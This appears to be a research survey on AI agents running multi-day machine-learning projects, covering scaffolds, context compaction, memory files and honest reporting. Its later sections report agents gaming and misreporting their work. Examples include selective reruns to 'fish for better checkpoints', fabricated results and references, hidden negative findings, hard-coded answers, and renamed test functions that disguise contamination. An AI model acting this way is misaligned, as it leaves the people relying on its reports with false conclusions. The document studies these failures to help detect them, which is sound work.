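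The missing checker does not seem to be the whole explanation, because agents' results in machine learning vary widely even when a score is available. They recovered nearly all of the performance gap in the weak-to-strong experiment. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the improvement from a training method that people had recently invented, even though the agents had a measurable goal. In *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), the best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score across 45 research tasks. On tasks that involve training a model from scratch, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The RSI Bench percentages make the results look worse than they are, because the best possible score can be unattainable, such as a loss of zero.

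The lack of a checker therefore seems to explain why agents settle for weak work better than it explains why they find so few new methods. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, but the mathematical work differed from the CRUX tasks in more than verifiability. The Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement and more than a century of published work, and Claude worked with a mathematician. The CRUX agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and nobody was allowed to tell them that they had given up on an idea too soon.

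## Keeping jobs, records and instructions in order over several days

Besides showing poor judgment, the CRUX agents seem to have lost some of their instructions, which probably also made them drift from their plans. Over several days, an agent has to start each job on the right machine, notice when it ends or fails, record results where it can find them again, and keep following the rules it got on the first day. How well it does this depends heavily on the scaffold.

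### Ten weeks of architecture research

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a project in which one agent did all the research on a single problem for about ten weeks. The paper calls the agent's model a frontier model and names it only in the supplementary files.

The agent had to design a vision transformer, a type of image classifier that normally uses a mechanism called attention to compare different places in an image. This one could use attention only to compare channels, the features that the network computes across the whole image. Most published recipes are for the normal design, so the agent couldn't simply copy one.

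The agent worked on a shared computing cluster, where jobs wait in a queue until processors are free, and ran one experiment at a time. Before each experiment, it read its research log, proposed a single change, and wrote down exactly what the change was, the reason for it and the expected resource use. Then it submitted the job and ended its turn. A small script watched the job's output and prompted the agent again when the job finished. The agent added the result to the log and applied the same keep-or-revert rule as Karpathy's loop.

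The agent submitted about 150 jobs, which used about 2,400 processor-hours. The median job took two and a half hours and the longest about six days. Queueing and training took up about 90% of the ten weeks.

| Phase | Accuracy at the start | Best accuracy | Share of changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 69.7% | 95.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, with access to research papers | 95.1% | 96.6% | 38% |
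| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 classes) | 81.3% | 83.4% | 32% |
| ImageNet (larger photos, 1,000 classes) | 77.7% | 77.9% | 12% |

An early change, adding a standard type of layer missing from the starting design, accounted for 21.4 of the 26.9 points gained on CIFAR-10. The network also grew from 1.7 to 5.8 million parameters. Many of the later gains are too small to distinguish from luck. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the agent kept several changes that gained 0.01 to 0.04 points. The classifier is therefore modest, and Safdar and Saadeldin present the agent's behavior as their main result.

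### Operational faults and their fixes

Most of the faults were mistakes that a new member of a laboratory might make once.

| Fault | What happened | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the turn too soon | The agent submitted a job and considered the work done without reading the result | A rule to end the turn after submitting, and a script that prompts the agent when the job finishes |
| Mistaking queued jobs for running ones | The agent misread the scheduler's output and interpreted results that didn't exist yet | A small program that answers only "queued", "running" or "finished" |
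| Training on the login machine | Twice, the agent started training on the shared computer that people use to reach the cluster | A written ban, and a script that refuses training commands there |
| An overlong log | The research log outgrew what the agent could use effectively | A short summary of the findings, which the agent rewrote from time to time |
| Token limits | Long sessions ran into the model provider's usage limits | Less material to reread at each turn |

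The first fix tells the agent to end its turn after submitting a job, as it was already doing. That was a mistake only because nothing called the model again afterwards. Once the script did so, stopping was better than repeatedly checking the queue, which uses tokens and gives the agent more chances to misread the result.

Two of the fixes also work even if the agent forgets them. If an agent overlooks a written ban on using the login machine, a script that rejects the command will still stop it unless the agent deliberately works around the script. When a program can check a rule, enforcing it this way is much safer than adding another line to the instructions.

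The agent solved some problems without help. When a late experiment crashed because part of the network was unused, it found the cause, changed one line and resubmitted the job. People still spent one to two hours a day watching the project during its active phases, and they unblocked the agent when it got stuck. Their list of interventions doesn't itemize this daily help.

The agent's caution was harder to fix. After an ambitious experiment clearly failed, it proposed only small changes for several turns, even though its instructions allowed another ambitious one. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small steps to the keep-or-revert rule, but that rule doesn't explain why the agent became more careful after a failure.

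For the second phase, the researchers gave the agent access to research papers, let it change the code as well as the settings, and required it to cite a source for each idea or declare the idea its own. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, though permission to change code could by itself explain much of the increase. For ImageNet, the researchers required bold structural ideas and asked the agent to assess how new each one was. They also listed five possible directions, and the agent tried versions of all five.

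These rules worked only for a while. Late in the ImageNet phase, a new type of layer raised accuracy by 0.26 points. The agent's next five proposals were all variations on that layer, and all five failed. It repeatedly wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation. The agent judged the novelty of its own proposals, which may be why the rule had little effect.

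### How compaction loses information

The architecture agent's log mattered because its context window could not hold ten weeks of work. Compaction would have lost much of it, in several steps:

1. The window fills with messages, commands and outputs. According to *Slipstream* (2026), scaffolds usually start compaction well before the window is full, because models work less reliably with very long contexts.
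2. The model summarizes whatever seems important at that moment.
3. The scaffold discards the rest. In March 2026, Codex kept the summary and up to 20,000 tokens of the user's latest messages, as *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026) explains. It dropped the model's earlier answers, the outputs of its commands and the contents of files it had read.
4. The model continues from the summary. When the window fills again, it summarizes a context that already contains the first summary, so any detail missing from the first is missing from the second as well.

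Suppose the agent in the weekend project finds on Friday that a high learning rate ruins training, but only on one of its two datasets. The summary records only that high learning rates are unstable. On Sunday the agent is using the other dataset and avoids the setting that would have worked best. The summary could have been the same if the setting had failed on both datasets, so the agent can't tell from it which happened. *KVMem* (2026) makes this argument in general form. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that the model has to write the summary before it knows what it will later need to look up. Exact numbers and exceptions to general rules tend to be lost first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). Notes on experiments consist largely of these details.

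Agents can also lose instructions during compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them overall, or about 76% according to a second AI judge. They lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets a program needs a search function may still find that function in its half-finished code, but it can't recover an instruction like "don't choose checkpoints by test score" that way. The exploration rules that the CRUX agents ignored were also instructions about how to work.

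The losses could add up quickly over a long project. If each compaction independently kept 64% of the working instructions, only 26% would remain after three. The real figure may be higher, since an instruction kept in one summary is probably more likely to be kept in the next. However, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the ConPACT tests, in which compaction kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. The 64% and 17% figures are so far apart that neither is a good estimate for a particular project.

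A scaffold can avoid much of this loss by keeping a separate, unchanged copy of the user's constraints in the context. In the ConPACT tests, this preserved most of the constraints. The scaffold can also replace old command outputs with short placeholders and leave everything else unchanged. On a standard set of programming problems, this worked as well as summarizing and cost less.

Codex's experimental system of notes and searchable context windows also lets the model start a new window and continue from the saved notes, according to the forum post *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*. A better summary can't solve every problem with instructions, though. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes mistook a user's correction for a new goal and lost track of the original request, and reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping track of both the request and the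 correction.

### Files in place of memory

Files solve part of the problem because their contents don't change when the scaffold compacts the context. The agent saves each result with its exact settings as soon as the result is available, and keeps a short index of the files. After a compaction, the agent reads the index and opens only the files it needs. A new agent can take over in the same way.

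*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a system built around this idea. A coordinating agent chooses the next stage of the work and hands it to specialists that read papers, set priorities, write code or run experiments. The coordinator sees only short summaries and the index, while the specialists find the details in shared files. Agents can add to experiment logs but never rewrite them. The system keeps earlier versions of plans and analyses alongside the current ones, but it keeps no history of temporary coordination notes.

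Chen and colleagues tested AiScientist on two benchmarks, with 24 hours and one processor per task. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a language model grades the results in detail. MLE-Bench Lite consists of 22 past Kaggle competitions, and an agent earns a medal if its result would have placed high enough among the human contestants.

They then removed the shared files from the version running on the model GLM-5. Its PaperBench score fell from 33.7 to 27.3. On MLE-Bench Lite, the share of competitions in which it won a medal fell from 82% to 50%, a loss of seven medals in 22 competitions. The agents still submitted valid entries and won about as many bronze medals, but far fewer silver and gold ones. Good records therefore seem to matter more for improving a solution over many rounds than for getting a first version to work. The high-scoring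 PaperBench runs without shared files also needed more coding and experiments than the low-scoring ones, which could mean that the agents were repeating work.

Adding files to an ordinary coding agent might not help as much. AiScientist's specialists depend on the files to communicate, and without them they have little more than short summaries to work from. A single agent would still have its own recent context.

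Making an agent work longer did not raise its score on PaperBench. An agent running GLM-5 with a basic scaffold scored 22.6 and cost $4.90 per paper, while a version made to work for more steps scored 22.4 and cost $54.90. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 29.5 for $33.05, and AiScientist scored 33.7 for $12.20.

Files are useful only if the agent consults them and their contents are still true. At Amazon, an agent repeated a known failure despite a written warning. In the architecture project, the agent kept using settings from CIFAR-10 after it moved to CIFAR-100. One of these settings turned off mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images. This had raised accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 turning mixup on raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent retested such settings only after a person told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under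 which each finding held, so that a scaffold can schedule new tests when those conditions change.

Outdated notes can be worse than none. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which the facts changed over time. Agents whose memory only accumulated entries did worse than agents with no memory, but deleting entries that new evidence contradicted kept agents accurate. An experiment log should keep old results, but the agent's summary of its current beliefs needs regular correction.

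### What extra hours buy

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how much agents improve when they work longer. Its 134 tasks cover science and machine learning, software, optimization, professional work, mathematics and games, and would take human experts an average of 57.2 hours each. As they work, agents can test their solutions locally and submit them to a hidden scoring program, which returns a score or other feedback. Five models each had three 12-hour runs at nearly every task. Including some longer runs and side experiments, the agents worked for about 38,000 hours in total.

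The table shows the average of the best scores so far, out of 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

The averages closely follow the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

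where $S(t)$ is the average score after $t$ hours, $S_{\max}$ the ceiling that the score approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and $\beta$ the steepness of the rise. This is the same type of curve that METR uses for its time horizons, but it rises with the agent's own working time instead of falling with the human time for a task.

Opus 4.8 reached about three quarters of its final score in the first two hours. Fitting the curve to its scores in the table gives a ceiling of about 55 and a $\beta$ close to 1. With those values, each doubling of the time would roughly halve the gap to the ceiling, and a second 12 hours would add less than two points.

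ByteDance's explanation for this shape is that finished parts of a task help the agent finish others, while progress slows as fewer parts remain. If $x$ is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, this gives

$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta\,x(1-x)$$

ByteDance's curve uses the logarithm of time because the company assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed. The evidence supports the curve better than it supports this explanation. Best-so-far scores never fall, so their averages are bound to be smooth, and three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. But a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the average scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within a point, so it is useful for forecasting them.

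Progress on a single project can be uneven. On one task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the first detected gravitational wave from raw measurements. It submitted 224 attempts, and only 27 of them raised the score by at least 0.1 points. The run had stalled at three hours, but most of the improvement came after that. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, when GPT-5.5 concentrated on the weakest part of its analysis.

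*EdgeBench* also tested whether agents build on their earlier work or just get more chances to be lucky. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. Continuity helped, but the comparison doesn't show that the agent learned general lessons, because some of these tasks involve building large programs that an agent may never finish if it has to start again every two hours.

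### Thirty games with notes

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) comes closer to isolating what agents learn, because each attempt starts from the beginning and the agent carries over little more than its notes. The game, Earthborne Rangers, is a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. A person takes two to four hours to play through the part Epoch uses. Agents played it 10 or 30 times and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count.

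In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below an experienced player, who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Players choose a deck of cards before each game, and a strong deck may allow twice the score of a weak one. Yet each agent used just one of the 32 basic deck types in at least half of its practice games, and in some cases in all of them. The agents also kept making the same tactical mistakes. A written strategy guide helped them complete only two to three and a half more objectives, so poor notes were not the whole problem.

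More recent models learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's result after eight practice games with its result after none. In July, practice either made no difference to the models' results or made them worse. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models two or three more. GPT-6 Astra did so well by exploiting a single powerful card that Epoch AI banned the card.

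Better notes are a likely reason. An outside audit in July found that agents' notes contradicted themselves and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI has since seen stronger models take better notes and gain more from practice. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report on a collection of games whose rules players have to discover, describes Astra's notes as unusually precise and dense. The model invented a compact notation for the positions of objects and its planned moves.

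A machine-learning project resembles both tests. As in EdgeBench, code, data and checkpoints stay on disk and get better, so an agent can make progress for days without learning much. Knowing which ideas are worth another ten-hour run depends more on lessons from earlier attempts, and the July results suggest that models at the time were bad at drawing those lessons.

A larger context window may not help an agent keep its work in order, and the best setting evidently depends on the model and the task. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. In the board game, it did slightly better when the scaffold compacted its context at 250,000 tokens rather than when the window was nearly full. Early compaction made a much larger difference for two other models. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher with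 it, and Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower.

### Why agents stop early or overspend

A model has no clock, and a command's output looks the same whether the command took two seconds or ten hours, unless the scaffold adds the time or the agent looks it up. An agent can also end its run by accident when it pauses to report progress, because many scaffolds treat a message without a tool call as the final answer. Some of the agents on PostTrainBench that finished hours early may have stopped this way, though others probably judged the work complete.

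Showing agents their budget doesn't ensure that they use it. The CRUX agents checked theirs often and still left most of the money unspent. In the board game, Gemini 3.1 Pro knew it had four practice games left before the scored ones, but it ended each as quickly as possible instead of using them to try other decks.

Overspending is partly a failure to reserve money and time for the end. Each experiment can look affordable by itself, but the final measurement and the report have to come out of the same budget. With a total budget $B$, a reserve $R$ for the final stage and a cost $c$ per experiment, the agent can afford at most

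$$n = \frac{B - R}{c}$$

experiments. If the agent in the weekend project reserves 12 of its 72 hours, it has time for six ten-hour runs, or about five useful ones if one run in five fails. The calculation is trivial, but it needs a realistic value for $c$, which the agent can get by timing a short trial. It also has to repeat the calculation as the real costs come in. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that spent its whole CRUX budget in two days could have slowed down after the first.

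Scaffolds can take over some of this work. According to the blog post *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026), Codex's experimental mode shows the model its remaining token budget at every call, so the model can write less or compact its context early. This budget measures the space left in the context window, not the money or processor time left for the project.

Other mechanisms keep the agent from stopping. EdgeBench's standard setup restarts the agent after a crash and uses a stop hook, which intercepts the agent's attempts to end its run and sends it back to work. ByteDance also tested two additions on 14 tasks. In goal mode, the agent writes down a goal at the start and may mark it complete only after checking the result. In the Ralph loop, the scaffold starts a new agent with an empty context at least every two hours. The new agent first reads a progress report from the earlier agents, then works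 on the same files.

| Average score on 14 tasks | Standard setup | Goal mode | Ralph loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |

Goal mode seems to have helped the weaker model, while the differences for GPT-5.5 are too small to mean much. The effects on individual tasks were large and inconsistent. In the Ralph loop, GPT-5.5's score rose from 38.5 to 62.2 on a task about locating the source of groundwater pollution, but fell from 72.4 to 52.6 on building a compiler. A fresh start may help an agent abandon a bad approach, but may also make it lose its understanding of a large program. Some of the variation is also due to chance, since there were at most three runs per task. The comparison can't show how much the stop hook and automatic restarts help, because all three setups kept the agent working for the full 12 hours.

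## Measuring results and reporting them truthfully

An agent can keep perfect records and still misread them, or write a final report that omits whatever would weaken its conclusion. Someone who hands over a three-day project often reads only that report. Several groups have compared agents' reports with the underlying code and logs, and they found discrepancies for every system they tested, although some models invent results far more often than others.

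### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the agent in the weekend project reports that a new filter for the training data raised the score from 38% to 41%. Before the team can believe that the filter caused the gain, it needs:

1. A fair baseline. The agent should have tuned the version without the filter as carefully as the version with it.
2. A held-out test set.
3. Several seeds for each version.
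4. Equal compute. If the filtered version trained for twice as long, the extra training may explain the gain.
5. An account of every run, including the ones that crashed or did worse.

Telling a real gain from luck takes several seeds. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and a useless filter would appear to gain 3 points or more about one time in seven. With eight runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1 point, and a gain of 3 points or more would appear by luck less than one time in 700.

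Without an account of every run, the team can't tell whether those eight runs were all the agent did or the best eight of forty. Seeds are one of many things an agent can choose after seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists others, including the metric, the number of samples, the rules for excluding runs and whether to report pilot studies. Preregistration means writing these choices down before the experiment starts.

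P-hacking is trying many analyses and reporting the one that looks significant. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an agent that picks the best of many seeds or metrics is p-hacking even if it doesn't label the practice that way, and typical research agents keep no record of the comparisons they discarded.

### How much the best run flatters a method

Let each run's score vary around the method's true average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, following a normal distribution. The expected score of the best of $n$ runs is

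$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + m_n\,\sigma, \qquad m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ the chance that a standard normal number falls below $x$. The factor $m_n$ is 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The table gives the results for $\sigma = 2$ points.

| Number of runs | Average lead of the best run over the true average | Chance that the lead is 2 points or more |
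|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 58% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 82% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 97% |

So if an agent trains with a useless filter twenty times and compares the best run with a single baseline run, it will report an average gain of 3.7 points. Most of the inflation comes from the first few reruns. If the agent also used the best of twenty baseline runs, the expected gain would be zero.

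The inflation is larger if the agent picks a different run for each test. Suppose a run's luck is independent across four tests. Choosing whichever of ten runs has the best average inflates that average by about 1.5 points. Choosing the best run separately for each test inflates the average by the full 3.1 points, and no single model produced the resulting row of scores.

A fresh test removes the part of the gain that came from luck with the questions. Some of the variation between runs is of this kind, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The rest is real, since one seed may happen to produce a slightly better model than another, with standard deviation $\sigma_a$. The two add up as $\sigma^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2$. After the agent has picked the best of $n$ runs, that model's expected score on new questions is

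$$E[\text{fresh score}] = \mu + m_n\,\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma}$$

If all the variation comes from luck with the questions, $\sigma_a$ is zero and the whole 3.7-point gain disappears. If half the variance is real, about 1.9 points remain. The team may be happy to keep a model that is 1.9 points better, but the filter didn't cause the improvement. To test the filter, the team has to train again with new seeds, which brings the expected gain to zero if the filter has no effect.

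Gains that agents find sometimes hold in harder tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that their agents' best methods for reducing bad behavior also worked in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had trained.

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, October 2026) shows what can happen when an agent can't find a real gain. Each agent had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. The yardstick was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 processor-hours, enough to run eight processors for more than two weeks, and no internet access. The agents had to come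 up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and decide when to stop.

Sol's method improved on the baseline, but Fable 5's did not. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, so ignoring training time gave it an advantage. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's scope, the figure fell to the 15% mentioned earlier. Even that part seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to.

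Both agents nevertheless reported larger gains. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best results. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on how research agents misreport numbers, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, which inflates scores more than the other selection method described above. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

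In their write-ups, the agents also overstated how new their methods were. They explained the mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that their own reasoning showed they had relied on. The write-ups weren't directly untrue, Owen and Bye point out, but even a reader who checked each sentence might have come away believing that the agents had invented something useful.

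While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI ran the task on these models too, and gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after the adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorized | The highest score, from a partial reimplementation of SDPO |
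| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorized | Tried SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments |
| Claude Fable 5 | Given the paper | Still below the original |

Astra searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but never mentioned SDPO in its account of the method. The change that Fable 5.1 presented as its main innovation contributed little to its score. None of the agents matched the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, is still a bottleneck.

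This evidence comes from a single method, SDPO, which is in the study because it worked, and it includes no human comparison. Most researchers with 3,000 processor-hours wouldn't invent something as good either, and even skilled people often struggle to reproduce a paper from its text. The 15% figure is therefore a poor measure of how agents compare with a typical researcher. The misleading reports are a more serious finding, because an agent that discovered nothing could have reported that honestly.

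### Papers compared with their code

InnovationEval involved few enough runs for people to examine the transcripts. ResearchArena covered many more papers but used older models. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 13 computer science topics. Each agent made three attempts per topic, and in each attempt it chose an idea, ran experiments and wrote a paper. This produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

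The Stanford Agentic Reviewer first scored the papers without seeing their code, on the 10-point scale used by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, data and logs. Finally, two of the human authors inspected each paper with its files and reviews. They concentrated on integrity because anyone can check whether a reported number matches the results file.

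| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that didn't match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
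| Working time in hours | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Without seeing the code, the reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average score between those of the human papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). But the reviewer could hardly tell these two human groups apart. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. The reviewing agents that had access to the files scored almost all of the papers below the acceptance threshold, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 was good enough for a top conference.

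The drop in scores is weaker evidence than the mismatch rates. Different reviewers produced the two sets of scores, so some of the drop may come from the second group being stricter. Also, nobody scored the human papers with access to their code, and those papers might have lost points as well.

Codex had the cleanest record, partly because it attempted less. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often labelled its papers as pilot studies. However, 41% of its papers had too little evidence to support much of a conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues repeated eight topics with Codex on faster processors, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

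Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up results when an experiment failed. But the mismatch rates also include papers whose settings differed from those in the code, which can happen through carelessness. The false references also include real papers cited with wrong details.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, checked individual claims instead of whole papers. Their coding agent extracted 6,978 claimed results from 144 AI-written papers, compared each with the code and ran the code where necessary. It confirmed half of them, couldn't verify 29%, and labelled 21% as fabrications. Most of the fabrications were experiments that differed from their description. In 45% of those cases, a fixed or simulated value replaced part of the experiment. One paper reported a system's success rate as 85.5%, but the program that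 was supposed to measure it added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85.

Again, "fabrication" covers more than lying, since another 24% of the mismatched experiments had a wrong formula or metric, which could be an honest mistake. The rates ranged from 0.4% of claims for FARS, the most recent system, to 54% for MLR-Agent, which used models from 2025. FARS may do better because it has newer models and a more elaborate scaffold, but the comparison can't separate these causes.

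### AutoResearchEval's 800 runs

AutoResearchEval, from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is the largest of these studies. It turns published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 tasks. The agent gets a summary of what researchers knew and what puzzled them, but not the method or the answer. Only 30 of the tasks have a score to raise. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, for 800 runs in total.

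Experts read complete runs and sorted the faults they saw into 45 patterns. Three of them then labelled the same 50 runs independently and revised the definitions over five rounds. Their final agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An AI judge with access to the code, logs and data labelled all 800 runs and had to support each label with specific evidence, such as a line in a log.

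On the 50 runs, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.75. About 85% of its labels were correct, and it found 81% of the faults that the experts had found. A language model that saw only the transcript and answered in one step found 64%. The judge's false alarms and misses nearly cancel, so the total number of faults should be about right. The error could be much larger for any one pattern, since Fei and colleagues don't report agreement by pattern. The experts had used these 50 runs to refine the definitions, so the judge might do somewhat worse on new runs.

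The judge found an average of 16 of the 45 patterns per run. In the most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then delivered the work without fixing it. In 78% of runs the agent exaggerated its findings or hid negative ones, and in 72% its code differed from the method it described.

One agent compared a simple, interpretable model with a neural network for forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The neural network had barely learned anything. The agent noted this in its own review and called the main finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract. It could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a trivial forecast instead.

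The systems differed little in the total number of faults, from 14 per run for Claude Opus 4.8 to 18 for Qwen3.7-Max. They differed far more in how often they made things up:

| Type of fabrication | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented results | 3% of runs (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) | 36% (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Invented or untraceable sources | 13% (GLM-5.2) | 61% (GPT-5 mini) |

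Better models may therefore mostly stop inventing numbers but still overstate what the numbers mean. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this only loosely, because their three agents also differed widely in how often the papers they wrote matched the files.

Fei and colleagues attribute most of the faults to the lack of a "metacognitive loop", meaning the ability to check one's own work, act on what the check reveals and question the method. They locate the problem in the models because all eight systems had it, but their design can't establish this because six of the systems used the same scaffold, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one scaffold. In every system, the agent also reviewed its own report, and nothing made it respond to the review. Fei and colleagues suggest that a scaffold could reject a report until the agent fixed the flaw or withdrew the claim, but they didn't test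 this. The CRUX agents behaved better in this respect. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them.

### Error, selection and gaming

A false result can come from a mistake, selective reporting of real results, or deliberate gaming of the score (reward hacking). Better checks help with mistakes, but an agent that games its score may learn to get around them.

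One run in AutoResearchEval appears to contain a plain error. The agent found in the literature that cells keep their free zinc at roughly 10 to 100 picomolar, but a normal cell in its simulation had 0.46 picomolar. The agent then reported increases of several hundredfold in cancer cells, most of which came from the faulty starting value. It never compared that value with the correct range, which was in its own report.

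In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a researcher describes a similar lapse by Claude Fable 5 in September. The model's tables of results were accurate, but it made three unsupported claims about how the study worked, including one about the purpose of a program used in the study. When the researcher challenged it, Fable replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The confession is weak evidence of the cause, since a model may accept an accusation as readily as it made the original claim.

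A report can be selective even if every number in it is genuine. The evidence is in what it leaves out, such as when the logs contain thirty training runs and the report describes only three. The InnovationEval reruns are an example, and the agents' comments show that they were more than an oversight. Agents' behavior also seems to depend heavily on the situation. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), leading agents refused to select results in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another, so an agent that behaved well on one project may not behave well on the next. The paper proposes a statistical method, selective replay, to detect this selection and correct for it.

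Two runs in AutoResearchEval are clear cases of gaming. One task asked for a program that learns to solve equations from examples. The instructions happened to mention the exact solution of one equation, so the agent submitted that formula and never opened the training data. In the other run, the agent had to search for the best way to protect a quantum computer from errors. It wrote a real search program but left the search off by default, so the program returned a stored answer unless someone switched the search on.

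That agent openly described the arrangement in a code comment, so agents don't always hide their gaming. Fable 5 was also open about it in the CIFAR-10 speedrun, and its notes separated the timing tricks from the real improvements. By contrast, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied test problems on PostTrainBench, which made the contamination harder to spot. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating research results".

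The final report usually can't show whether an agent misreported its results knowingly or by accident. The files show whether a number is wrong, and the job log shows whether the agent left out runs. Only the transcript can show whether the agent knew, and even that isn't conclusive because, as *Beyond fabrication* notes, a model's stated reasoning need not match what produced its answer. The direction of the mistakes is another clue. If accidental errors were as likely to hurt the agent's method as to help it, ten errors would all help it only about one time in a thousand. But an honest agent could still produce a lopsided pattern by double-checking only disappointing results.

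### What checking costs

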